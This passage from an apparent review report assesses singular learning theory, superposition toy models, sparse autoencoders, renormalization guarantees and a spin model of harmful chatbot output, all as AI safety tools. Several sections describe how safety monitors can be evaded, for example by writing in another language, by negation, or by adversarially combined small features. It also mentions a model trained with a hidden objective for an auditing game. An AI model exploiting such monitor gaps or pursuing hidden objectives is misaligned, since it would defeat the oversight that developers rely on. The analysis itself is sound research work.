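Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, reverse this calculation to find the change in training data that would produce a desired change in the network. They first tried it on the 3-million-parameter design from the stage study, varying the weight given to the words most closely tied to the induction circuit and training four models at each of four settings. With no weight on those words, the circuit hardly formed. With two or four times the normal weight, it formed sooner. Models at the highest setting often had three induction heads, compared with one or sometimes two normally.

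In a second experiment, transformers had to judge whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network could then get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. Testing it on the left-out strings shows which rule it learned, since only networks that check nesting reject them.

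Networks trained on the original data scored an average of 0.31 on these strings, and most had learned to count. Wang and Murfet then added strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets, because their measurements implied that these strings would raise λ for the nesting rule. All 100 networks trained on the new data learned to count, and the average score fell to 0.004. Different additions, meant to raise λ for counting, increased the score to 0.497, but not by the intended mechanism, since λ fell for both rules and fell more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a method designed for small changes.

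Both rules reject the added strings, so no single example favoured one rule over the other. An addition to the data that looks neutral can therefore still affect which rule a network learns. Because this effect appeared in real trained networks, it is a stronger warning than the free energy formula alone.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) used a much larger model, a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Reward models score the answers of another AI system during training, and they often prefer long and heavily formatted answers even when those answers are wrong. The researchers calculated how much weight to give each pair of answers in the training data and retrained the model. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model preferred the correct answer.

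| Test | Original data | Reweighted data |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is plainer than the wrong one | 42.4 | 56.6 |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6 | 69.1 |
| Correct answer is longer or more formatted | 87.6 | 73.6 |
| Overall score on this benchmark | 66.9 | 66.4 |
| Separate benchmark | 77.4 | 76.0 |

The model relied less on style, as intended, but did not become more accurate overall. The researchers had also set their target using the same benchmark that showed the gain. A more detailed target raised the overall score by 1.7 points but lowered the score on a separate benchmark by 4.3.

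The first version also got worse at recognizing good answers to harmless requests in the benchmark's safety section. Wang and colleagues traced this decline to a small group of training pairs and confirmed the cause by removing those pairs' influence. The same weights reduced the style bias in models with 2 and 27 billion parameters without any new measurements, and partly worked on a model of a different design. This is the largest practical test of the approach so far, and its results don't depend on whether training passes through phases.

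### Vaintrob's critique

Dmitry Vaintrob, who came to AI safety from mathematics, accepts Watanabe's theorem but doubts that it describes real networks. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (SLT is singular learning theory), he compares the theorem to the harmonic oscillator, the physicist's model of a weight on a spring. Under certain assumptions, every physical system behaves like a harmonic oscillator in some limit, but a given system may be far from that limit.

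Watanabe's theorem applies to a fixed network as the amount of data goes to infinity. Modern networks have billions of weights, and Vaintrob argues that in the worst case, the data needed for the formula to hold grow exponentially with some power of the number of weights, so no real data set could be large enough. He admits this alone is not decisive, because worst cases often don't occur in practice.

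His next objection is that exact singularities are fragile. Suppose the loss depends on one weight x as x⁴, which gives λ = 1/4. Adding a tiny term such as 0.001x² raises λ to 1/2, the value for a non-singular model with one weight. Rounding, noise or a slight mismatch between network and task can add such terms. However small the added x² term is, it doubles λ and so changes the theorem's prediction for infinite data.

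In this example, though, the tiny term becomes important only at around a million examples (1/0.001²). With far fewer, the learner behaves as if λ were 1/4. The singular formula can therefore be a good approximation, in Norton's sense, if small effects are clearly separated from large ones. Vaintrob gives two cases in which he thinks they aren't clearly separated.

One example is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Networks that learn it often show grokking, a delayed jump in performance on new examples. They first memorize the training examples, then learn the general rule long after their training error has fallen to almost nothing. This looks like the sort of transition that singular learning theory should explain.

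Vaintrob points to a study that analysed the task with mean-field theory, which treats each neuron as responding to the average effect of all the others. It found that, to a first approximation, each neuron's weights are a random draw from one fixed distribution. The free energy is then a sum of contributions from many neurons, and does not come from the shape of the loss around one singular point. The theories also predict different values, since Watanabe's λ is always a ratio of whole numbers, while the mean-field value is an integral that depends on the whole distribution. According to Vaintrob, experiments confirm the mean-field prediction.

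The other case is low-rank factorization, in which engineers approximate a large table of weights by the product of two thinner ones. A table's singular values measure how strongly it acts in each of its main directions. Singular learning theory makes a special prediction if some of these values are exactly zero and there is enough data to tell the others from zero. Vaintrob says that in real networks most singular values follow a power law, with the i-th value proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. If α is 0.4, the 1,000th value is 6 per cent of the first, and the 1,001st is 0.04 per cent smaller than the 1,000th, so there is no natural point after which to treat the values as zero. He reports that the singular formula then gets even the general form of the free energy's growth wrong.

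Vaintrob considers this second case especially damaging, but he omits much of the mathematics and mentions possible replies. For example, the few values that don't follow the power law might matter most, or factorization might be a poor guide to learning in general.

Measurements by Ji and colleagues fit his picture. They found no gap between steep and flat directions in their billion-weight model. If the theory's limit applies, estimates of λ should level off as nβ increases, but over the range where the model's predictions stayed intact, the estimate kept growing, roughly 15-fold for a hundredfold increase in nβ. Ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate, and the remainder did not indicate a component's role.

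### What remains without the theorem

The theory's proponents had already conceded some of this. In 2024 Murfet told AXRP that it was unclear whether phases and phase transitions matter in very large models, and called it an empirical question. Hoogland likewise presents Bayesian learning as an idealization whose predictions researchers must check in real networks. Urdshals and colleagues cite a proof by Zhongtian Chen and Murfet that β acts like the resolution of a microscope. On that view, λ̂ describes the loss at a chosen scale, where a nearly singular direction can count as singular. This partly answers the objection about fragility, but it doesn't rescue the predictions for modular addition or factorization.

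A better defence is that the measurements don't depend on the theorem. The formula for susceptibility holds for any smooth loss, singular or not. Vaintrob makes the same point and praises much of the experimental work. He and Nina Panickssery found that λ̂ tracked the complexity of what networks had learned in modular addition, which helped distinguish networks that had memorized examples from networks that had found the rule. He would just prefer to call such results thermodynamic, since they rely on general links between physics and Bayesian learning.

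Choosing training data is the most defensible of the proposed safety uses, because a developer can calculate new weights for the data, retrain the model and discard the result if it is worse. Tracing an unwanted side effect to particular training examples is also useful, because the developer can test the explanation by removing them. Both uses require a behaviour that someone can already measure, so they offer little protection against a failure that no benchmark has yet revealed.

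The case for monitoring is weaker. One estimate for the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model took about three and a half hours on a single graphics processor, so a developer could repeat it throughout training. A sudden change in the estimate would be a good reason to run extra tests on that version of the model, but a smooth curve would not justify skipping any, because a dangerous ability might form without affecting the estimate. To justify relying on it further, researchers would have to predict transitions in large models before they happen and report the number of misses and false alarms.

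A developer can't use the free energy formula to calculate how much data is enough to get a model past a dangerous shortcut. The calculation requires the loss and learning coefficient of both the shortcut and the solution that would replace it, and training may not have reached one of them yet.

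## Toy models of superposition, the tools built on them and proposed guarantees

Trained networks are hard to interpret partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as a mention of a particular person, and the dimensions are the separate numbers a layer can use to record features. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to inspect in full. They hoped to make it possible to list everything a network represents. Other researchers have since built tools on the idea and tested them on real tasks.

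### Two features in one dimension

In the toy model, an input x is a list of n feature values. The network compresses it into a shorter list of m numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to recover the original as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants. Each feature has its own column in W, which gives the direction that represents the feature in the compressed space. Training reduces the squared difference between x′ and x, and the experimenter can make errors on some features count more than others. The features are sparse, which means that each one is zero in most inputs.

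The smallest interesting case has two equally important features, one dimension and no constants. Each feature is independently active with probability p. An active feature has a random value between 0 and 1, and the average square of that value is 1/3.

If the network stores only the first feature, it recovers that one perfectly and always outputs zero for the second, so the expected error is p/3. If it stores the two in opposite directions, the single compressed number is x₁ − x₂. When only one feature is active, the sign shows which one, and the ReLU sets the other output to zero, so there is no error. When both are active, which happens with probability p², each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, so the expected error across both outputs is p²/3.

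Tom McGrath of DeepMind, who commented on the paper when it came out, found a third pattern that Elhage and colleagues had missed. The network can store both features in the same direction and output half their sum for each.

| Storage pattern | Weights | Expected error | p = 0.1 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature only | 1, 0 | p/3 | 0.033 | 0.267 |
| Opposite directions | 1, −1 | p²/3 | 0.003 | 0.213 |
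| Same direction | 1/√2, 1/√2 | p/3 − p²/4 | 0.031 | 0.107 |

At p = 0.1, storing the features in opposite directions gives a tenth of the error of storing only one. The third pattern is better once p exceeds 4/7, because the features are usually active together and their average is a fair guess for each.

The ReLU is essential here because without it, storing the features in opposite directions would give a loss of 2p/3, twice the loss from ignoring one of them. The deep linear network is therefore not useful for studying superposition.

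### Abrupt changes that become gradual

Suppose the second feature matters less than the first, with importance I below 1. Ignoring it gives a loss of Ip/3, and storing both features in opposite directions gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6. The two losses are equal when I = p/(2 − p), which is about 0.053 at p = 0.1. If the network could use only these two patterns, the second feature's weight would jump from 0 to −1 as its importance rose above that value.

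Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of importance and sparsity and saw similar jumps. Physicists call such a jump a first-order transition, whereas the magnetization of an Ising magnet grows continuously from zero. But McGrath allowed the weights to take any value and found that one of the changes between patterns is smooth. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, repeated the experiments and found that the map of storage patterns was quite different with other activation functions.

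When 400 equally important features share 30 dimensions, they form opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, depending on how sparse the features are. During training, features can jump from one arrangement to another, and the loss drops when they do. Elhage and colleagues suspected that smooth loss curves in large models consist of many such small jumps. They also saw a good chance that the geometry was at least partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

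Later work on larger versions supports that caution. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same model with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, some features had almost no representation and the rest had a clear one. As the experimenters increased the width, the number of represented features grew continuously until it included all of them. The width at which this happens grows roughly as

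m* ∼ E ln(n/E),

where E is the average number of active features. For these networks the formula gives about 265, multiplied by a constant of order one that depends on how much the feature values vary.

Superposition appeared at every width tested, but the overall transition was continuous, unlike the sudden switch in the two-feature model. Anyone who had used that model to predict how a large network changes with width would have correctly expected superposition but wrongly expected the transition to be sudden.

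### From the toy model to sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They thought the most promising approach was to list all of a network's features, because someone with a complete list could check that certain kinds of feature, or certain connections between features, do not exist. Researchers now call this plan enumerative safety, and in this report's terms it aims at an assurance.

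In the toy model, the researchers know the features because they generated the data. In a language model nobody knows them, so someone has to find the directions afterwards or train a model without superposition. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, takes the first approach. It is a separate small network that learns to reproduce the activity h of one layer in a language model:

z = ReLU(Ah + a)

ĥ = Dz + d

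The list z is much longer than h, often ten or more times as long, and its entries are called latents. Training chooses the tables A and D and the constants a and d to minimize the difference between ĥ and h plus a penalty for using many latents at once. Researchers hope that each latent will then correspond to one feature. They label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, such as mentions of living rooms.

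The argument from the toy model to safety starts with the claim that a network can store sparse features in overlapping directions. Using SAEs further assumes that language models do this and that training an SAE finds the directions a model actually uses. Enumerative safety also requires the list of features to be complete, or at least to include everything dangerous. Elhage and colleagues provided good evidence for the first step and acknowledged that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

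### Harmful prompts and living rooms

For several years researchers mostly judged SAEs by how well they reproduced a layer's activity and how easily people could interpret the latents. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested them on a practical safety task, recognizing prompts from users with harmful intentions. Their baseline was a linear probe, a classifier that computes a single weighted sum of a layer's activity. They expected SAEs to do better than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier using only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

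Instead, the linear probe did best on new datasets with jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) that the classifiers had not seen in training. It scored about 0.999, where the score is the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A classifier based on a single latent was much worse. One with about 20 latents could fit the training data but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

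The SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. A latent for question marks separated the two classes very well, and they realized that only the harmless prompts included questions. They still lowered the priority of basic SAE research, partly because other groups had also reported disappointing results.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had run a broader comparison on 113 datasets. The tasks ranged from spotting front-page headlines to checking whether one sentence follows from another. They also made the tasks harder by using few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. On average the SAEs gave no advantage in any of these conditions.

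Their results also show that a weak baseline can make SAEs look much more useful than they are. When both methods used only the last word of each text, SAE classifiers beat the baseline on 2.2 per cent of the datasets. This rose to 19.6 per cent when the SAE classifiers could use the whole text and the baseline still used only the last word, but fell to 8.7 per cent when the baseline could use the whole text too.

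A latent can also respond mainly to English words rather than to the concept its label suggests. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French. A monitor built on a latent labelled "planning a cyberattack" could fail in the same way if the attacker wrote in another language.

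### The case for SAEs and the problem of missing features

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that these experiments tested the wrong thing. He argued that even an SAE that split a model's activity perfectly into its true features might not produce better classifiers, because a classifier that uses fewer features does not necessarily generalize better. Kantamneni and colleagues had made a similar concession. Marks thinks interpretability is more valuable for tasks where people cannot collect the data needed to train an ordinary classifier.

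He and his colleagues had reported more favourable results in 2025 from an auditing game. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and teams that didn't know the objective tried to find it. Three of the four teams succeeded, and SAEs were among the tools they used. But Marks later noted that semantic search, which looks for texts in the training data by meaning, was a good baseline in the same game. The result supports SAEs as one way to discover a problem, though not necessarily the best.

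Marks also accepted that those who had hoped for enumerative safety should become considerably more pessimistic. The most direct evidence on that hope comes from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, in which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data with known features and counted how many of them SAEs recovered. In the ICML version, three of four leading designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features.

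Given these numbers, a developer would learn very little from an unsuccessful search. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has some dangerous feature, and searches for it with an SAE that finds 9 per cent of features. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 9.2 per cent. This assumes that the dangerous feature is as easy to find as any other, but a rare one may well be harder to find because it contributes so little to the reconstruction. If the search does find the feature, the developer has a good reason to run further tests.

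Some of these failures may come from the design of SAEs rather than the theory of superposition. *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, another 2026 paper, points out that an SAE calculates its latents with one fixed formula, while older sparse coding methods search for the best combination of features for each input. The fixed formula makes SAEs fall systematically short of those methods. A better method could therefore recover more features, but no such method could solve one case in the toy model. If two features often occur together and the network has room for only one, it may store their sum and discard their difference, and the layer's activity then lacks the information needed to separate them.

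Even a complete list of features would not explain how the features affect one another. When feature directions overlap, some of the weights between features exist only because of the overlap and perform no useful function. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these interference weights and consider them a central issue for explaining a model's behaviour in general. Researchers can partly avoid the issue by explaining one response at a time, but such an explanation doesn't tell a developer how the model will respond to a different prompt.

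As of 2026, SAEs are a reasonable tool for exploring a model or dataset and suggesting what to test. They do not come close to providing the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues wanted, and they are least reliable when a developer uses them to rule out a dangerous feature.

### A toy model that worked for the wrong reason

Elhage and colleagues believed that networks can compute in superposition as well as store features in it. They trained networks with 40 hidden neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. One absolute value normally needs two ReLU neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative. Each neuron served a single feature when the features were dense, but many when they were very sparse.

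Adler and Shavit proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of tasks, a network that computes k features in superposition needs at least on the order of √(k ln k) neurons and k ln k parameters. For a million features, this comes to a few thousand neurons and about 14 million parameters, ignoring constant factors. The proof covers every network that performs such a task, so it can support an assurance that a much smaller network will not perform it. However, the minimum number of neurons is so low that it would hardly restrict a modern language model.

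In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a toy model of "compressed computation". It appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, and its loss was lower than a network could reach by computing 50 of the functions and ignoring the rest. This looked like computation in superposition, and researchers could use the small network to test their methods for decomposing larger ones.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) found a different cause. The inputs passed through the neurons and also along a noisy channel that mixed them slightly. This had the same effect as adding an unintended mixing matrix, a table of small cross-connections, to the network's target outputs. The researchers split the training objective into the ReLU functions and the mixing, then varied the size of the mixing. The published abstract reports that the network's advantage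 grew with the size of the matrix and vanished when they removed it.

Robustness analysis was useful here because the researchers removed a suspected cause and the result disappeared. The failure is also a warning about toy models in general, because the explanation was wrong even though the network had only 50 neurons and its designers had chosen everything about it. Its low loss was real, so nobody would have noticed the error from the loss alone. Researchers have since reported that a similar network, trained with a different loss, probably does compute in superposition, so the idea may still be right.

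The mistake did little harm because the model was used only for research. If engineers had used the model to validate a tool for detecting hidden computation in language models, they might have concluded that the tool worked when it had only learned to detect the mixing matrix.

### Superposition and the size of language models

The toy model has done better at predicting how performance improves with size. A language model's loss falls as a power of its size, a pattern called a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a version of the toy model to investigate whether superposition could explain this pattern in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. One of the three is Ziming Liu, whose defence of toy models appeared earlier.

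They gave the features different frequencies, because some words and concepts are much more common than others, and controlled the amount of superposition by changing weight decay. With weak superposition, the network represents only the most common features, and its loss is the total frequency of the features it leaves out. The loss then follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as m^(−(α−1)), where m is the network's width. For α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13 per cent.

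With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the errors come from overlaps between them. If ν directions of length one share m dimensions, the largest squared overlap between any two of them is at least

(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)),

which is close to 1/m when ν is much larger than m. With 50,000 features, this minimum is 0.00098 for a width of 1,000 and 0.00048 for a width of 2,000. The loss is roughly proportional to the squared overlaps, so doubling the width halves it. This held for a wide range of feature frequencies, although very steep ones changed the exponent.

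Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models. They found strong superposition in all of them, and a loss roughly inversely proportional to the width. The result also agreed with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of many language models.

This is much better support than most toy models receive, because the researchers measured both the predicted exponent and the proposed cause in the target. But it doesn't settle the question, because the toy model leaves out all the layers between a language model's input and output, other theories also predict power laws, and larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, which makes the effect of width hard to isolate. Guo and colleagues add that the toy model's loss falls as one over the width only above the critical width m*.

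The theory could help a developer decide how wide to make a model, and a mistake would soon show up in the loss. It is less directly relevant to safety, and what it implies there is somewhat discouraging. Among models of the same width, those with more superposition had a lower loss. A developer who trained a model without superposition, so that each neuron would be easier to interpret, would therefore probably have to accept worse performance or pay for a larger model. Elhage and colleagues had already found this trade-off in their own toy model.

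### What renormalization would have to provide

If nobody can list every feature, a safety argument might instead show that the missing ones don't matter. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose using renormalization for this, because it separates relevant details from irrelevant ones. They are mainly researchers at PrincInt and several physics institutes, including Vaintrob, the critic of singular learning theory. They present the proposal as a research agenda and have not yet produced a guarantee.

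They want guarantees that changing only the details left out of a simplified description of the network cannot alter a measured quantity, such as how often the network deceives its users, by more than ε. This requires a researcher to choose the quantity and the acceptable error ε, and to find a rule for simplifying the network. The rule should produce a smaller set of features, rank them by their effect on the quantity, and bound the combined effect of everything else. Physicists call this last property separation of scales.

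In a magnet, scale means distance, but a network has no obvious scale. Greenspan and colleagues discuss several candidates, including the length of a stretch of text and, in image generators, the amount of noise. The number of latents in an SAE may be another, since a latent for scientists may split into separate ones for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer as that number increases. Greenspan and colleagues expect the right scale, if there is a single one, to combine several of these. Width and learning rate don't count because they are settings that influence what a network learns, not levels of detail within it.

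A renormalization scheme also needs locality, which keeps small details from having large effects far away. In a network, "near" could mean neighbouring words, related concepts or inputs that the network treats as similar. Even in physics, a poor choice can ruin the method. Removing some of the arrows from a two-dimensional Ising magnet and calculating how the rest interact gives an exact answer, but it includes long-distance interactions and is hard to use.

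Greenspan and colleagues don't claim that modern networks are renormalizable in the strict sense, and they see no fundamental reason why networks must have the fixed points on which universality classes depend. They expect strict separation of scales to appear first in toy models and under restricted conditions. They consider a probabilistic guarantee reasonably achievable and a strict bound a more distant ideal.

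Suppose a simplified description of a network leaves out 10,000 directions, and a change of one unit along any of them shifts a risk score by 0.001. If each changes by one unit with a random sign, the shifts mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. If an attacker finds an input that makes all the shifts add up, the total is 10. A bound on each direction separately, or on typical inputs, would miss this. A worst-case guarantee would have to cover the combinations an attacker might look for, even if they are unlikely among ordinary inputs.

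It also matters how researchers decide which directions to leave out. A common method is to keep those along which the activity varies most. Suppose one feature has a value of 1 on one input in a million and is otherwise zero, while another always fluctuates by about 0.01. Their variances are about 0.000001 and 0.0001, so the method would discard the first feature sooner, although its effect is a hundred times larger when it occurs. Greenspan and colleagues would rank features by their effect on the chosen quantity, which is better. But researchers can only measure that effect on inputs they have thought of, unless they have a theory that covers other inputs.

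In the DeepMind experiments, some details that seemed unimportant on familiar kinds of prompt mattered more on new ones. Besides the classifiers based on latents, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the layer, which lacks only what the SAE left out. On familiar kinds of prompt, this probe scored only 0.0018 lower than a probe on the original activity. On the new prompts it scored 0.048 lower, a loss about 27 times as large. For this quantity, the scales were well separated on the familiar prompts but much less so on the new ones.

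Toy models of superposition would be a sensible place to test the proposal, because their features and overlaps are known exactly. Elhage and colleagues had already attacked theirs with small, carefully chosen changes to the input. These attacks became more than three times as damaging once superposition formed, because each one exploited many slight overlaps at once. A scheme that discarded those overlaps because each is small would give a false guarantee even for this model.

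## A spin model of attention that claims to forecast harmful output

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have a formula meant to predict when a language model will start producing harmful text. They treat the words of a conversation as spins, the arrows in a model of a magnet, and calculate how many acceptable outputs will come before the first undesirable one. George Washington University's *New Paper Explores Jekyll and Hyde Tipping Point in AI* (2025) presented the formula as a platform for discussions between the public, policymakers and companies. The algebra is correct, but the tests are much weaker because they cover few cases, mostly in small models without safety training, and some were almost certain to pass.

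### Attention as a weighted average

A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. The dot product of two vectors is the sum you get by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. The dot product is large when both arrows are long and point in similar directions.

An attention head uses dot products to calculate how much each token so far should influence what comes next. It multiplies the tokens' vectors by learned matrices to get a query for the latest token and a key for every token. The dot product of the query with each key is a score. The head raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the attention weights add up to one. For example, scores of 1 and 0 give weights of 73 and 27 per cent. The head then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values,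 to get the context vector.

*Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) points out that physicists use the same formula for a magnet. If the energy of two spins is minus their dot product, the attention weights are the probabilities e^(−E/kT) from the Ising model with kT = 1, and the context vector is a kind of magnetization. These spins can point in any direction and have different lengths. The match is exact for a single head with suitable vectors, but the tipping formula needs only dot products and doesn't rely on any established result about magnets.

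### Deriving the tipping point

Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, derived the formula for one attention head. They left out the learned tables, so the queries, keys and values are all the original vectors. Their later papers also sort tokens and sentences by meaning into four groups, called basins: A for neutral content such as the question "Is the Earth flat?", B for desirable content ("round"), D for undesirable content ("flat") and C for anything else. Each basin is represented by its average vector, or centroid. At each step the model outputs whichever of B and D has the larger dot product with the context vector.

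Suppose the conversation so far consists of P₁, P₂ and so on, and the model has since produced n outputs of type B.

1. The latest output is B, so the attention weight on each Pᵢ is proportional to e^(Pᵢ·B), and the weight on each B is proportional to e^(B·B).
2. The context vector c is therefore proportional to Σ e^(Pᵢ·B) Pᵢ + n e^(B·B) B.
3. The model switches to D when c·D exceeds c·B.
4. Inserting c gives the condition n (B·D − B·B) e^(B·B) > Σ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) e^(Pᵢ·B).

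If B·D is larger than B·B, the switch comes after

n* = Σ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) e^(Pᵢ·B) / [(B·D − B·B) e^(B·B)]

outputs of type B, rounded up to a whole number. The numerator measures how strongly the conversation so far favours B. If it is negative, D comes at once and n* is 0. The denominator measures how much each new B adds to the pull of D. If B·D is smaller than B·B, each B makes the next one more likely and the model never switches.

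The context vector turns gradually from the prompt towards B as the prompt's share of the attention shrinks, and only the choice between B and D changes abruptly.

A delayed switch is possible only if D's vector is longer than B's, because no vector of B's length or shorter has a dot product with B greater than B·B. But many transformers rescale their vectors to a standard length before each attention layer, so length may not have the same effect in them.

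### A worked example

In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) illustrate the formula with the vectors A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). These give A·B = 0.32, A·D = 0.21, B·B = 0.64 and B·D = 0.72. The denominator is 0.08 × e^0.64, or about 0.152. The conversation so far is ACCA, and two versions of C give different results.

| | C = (0.2, 0.2) | C = (−0.2, −0.2) |
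|---|---|---|
| C·B | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| C·D | 0.28 | −0.28 |
| Contribution of the two As to the numerator | 0.303 | 0.303 |
| Contribution of the two Cs to the numerator | −0.282 | 0.205 |
| n* before rounding | 0.14 | 3.34 |
| n* | 1 | 4 |

In the first version, C points partly towards D and cancels most of the prompt's preference for B, so the model switches after one desirable output. In the second, C points away from D, which delays the switch until after the fourth desirable output.

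Small errors in the vectors can greatly change the forecast. If the first number in D is 0.85 instead of 0.9, the second version gives n* = 8 instead of 4. At 0.79, the model never switches. The forecast also depends on an effective temperature, which divides the dot products in the exponents of the full formula and is 1 in this example. GPT-2's heads use vectors of 64 numbers, so the usual scaling corresponds to a temperature of √64, or 8. At that temperature, the first version switches immediately and the second after six outputs.

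The formula's predictions depend on the vectors it is given. In their first paper, Johnson and Huo concluded that being polite to a chatbot makes almost no difference, because words such as "please" are likely to be perpendicular to both B and D and so add nothing to the numerator. A few months later, they gave polite content a vector that was not perpendicular, and it changed the sequence of outputs. The formula is compatible with either result until someone measures the vectors in a real model.

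### Eighteen cases and a weak baseline

In the February 2026 paper, Johnson and Huo measured the vectors in six models with 124 to 410 million parameters, including the original GPT-2 from 2019. They asked each model three loaded questions, such as "Is the Earth flat?", and used "What is the capital of France?" as a control. They located B and D by running six example phrases of each kind through the model and averaging the vectors in its second-to-last layer. They then let the model generate one token and used the formula to predict whether the switch would be immediate or delayed.

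The predictions were right in 16 of the 18 cases without the control, while always predicting an immediate switch would have been right in 13. This is a small advantage, since a method that is right 72 per cent of the time would get at least 16 right about 9 per cent of the time by luck, even if the cases were independent.

The comparison is also partly circular. Johnson and Huo predict an immediate switch if the question plus the first generated token has at least as large a dot product with D as with B. They record the switch at the first step where the text so far meets this same condition, so a prediction of an immediate switch automatically matches the observation. If that accounts for the 13 immediate cases, only the other five tested the formula, and it got three of them right.

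In a second check, which did not use the vectors, Anthropic's Claude classified 704 generated sentences as desirable or undesirable, and people who classified them by hand agreed every time. In 16 of 18 cases, this check matched the result from the vectors on whether undesirable content appeared. But the undesirable class included off-topic and degenerate text as well as harmful text, and small models like GPT-2 produce a lot of off-topic and degenerate text. Undesirable sentences appeared in every case except the two where the methods disagreed, so predicting them every time would have done just as well.

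Both disagreements involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with "The Earth is flat", so its vector lies close to D although its meaning belongs to B. Johnson and Huo describe this as the boundary of their approximation. Both errors were false alarms, but negation could also make a monitor miss harmful output, because the vector for "Vaccines are not safe" may well lie close to the one for "Vaccines are safe".

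The vectors may also lean towards D because of shared words. "Is the Earth flat?" contains the key word of the undesirable answer, while the control question names neither Paris nor London. Johnson and Huo partly answer this by noting that vectors from the first layer give wrong predictions, so the method depends on something the model computes later. A better test would be to ask "Is the Earth round?" as well and see whether the prediction changes with the wording or with the model's behaviour.

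The results also depend on the choice of example phrases. When Johnson and Huo resampled the six phrases for each basin, the confidence intervals included zero for many combinations of model and question, so even the direction of the preference was uncertain. They rely instead on all six models leaning the same way on the flat Earth and vaccine questions. This agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because the models share a basic design and received the same questions and phrases.

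Johnson and Huo (2026) report 94 per cent accuracy on non-ambiguous cases in *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts from good to bad*, the version published in PNAS Nexus. The February test gives the same figure, 15 out of 16, when two borderline cases are excluded. Johnson and Huo admit that the model is extremely simplified and compare it to a paper plane, which can't capture all the details of modern aviation.

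Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, then added a seventh model, Pythia-12B, which has 12 billion parameters. The formula got 19 of 21 cases right, and they calculated that coin flips would do this well only about once in 9,000 tries. But a coin flip is the wrong comparison when most cases are immediate switches. If the first 18 observations stayed the same, always predicting an immediate switch would have scored between 13 and 16. If it scored 16, a method with that success rate would again get 19 or more right by luck about 9 per cent of the time.

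### From one attention head to a deployed chatbot

People who use chatbots rarely talk to a single attention head, so the formula matters for safety only if the mechanism survives in complete systems. Johnson and Huo's argument that it does has roughly these steps:

1. In a single simplified head, competition between dot products can cause a switch from B to D.
2. All transformers contain attention heads, so they all contain this competition.
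3. Their other parts can change the timing of the switch but do not remove the mechanism.
4. Safety training moves the basins but cannot remove the competition.
5. Commercial chatbots behave as the formula implies.

The first step is correct algebra. The second is true of dot products in general, but not always of the attention scores they represent in the formula. Johnson and Huo argue that one can treat their vectors as the result of applying the learned tables, which works if the tables for queries and keys are the same. In trained models the tables usually differ, so the score with B as the query and D as the key differs from the score with the roles swapped, and a single number B·D can't represent both.

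For the third step, Johnson and Huo simulated a full transformer block with ten attention heads, the usual rescaling of vectors, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. They ran it with 50 sets of random weights. The model switched to D within 12 steps in all 50 runs, and at exactly step 5 in 40 of them. With attention alone, it switched at step 4. Johnson and Huo conclude that the full block is "operationally indistinguishable" from the simple picture to within about one step.

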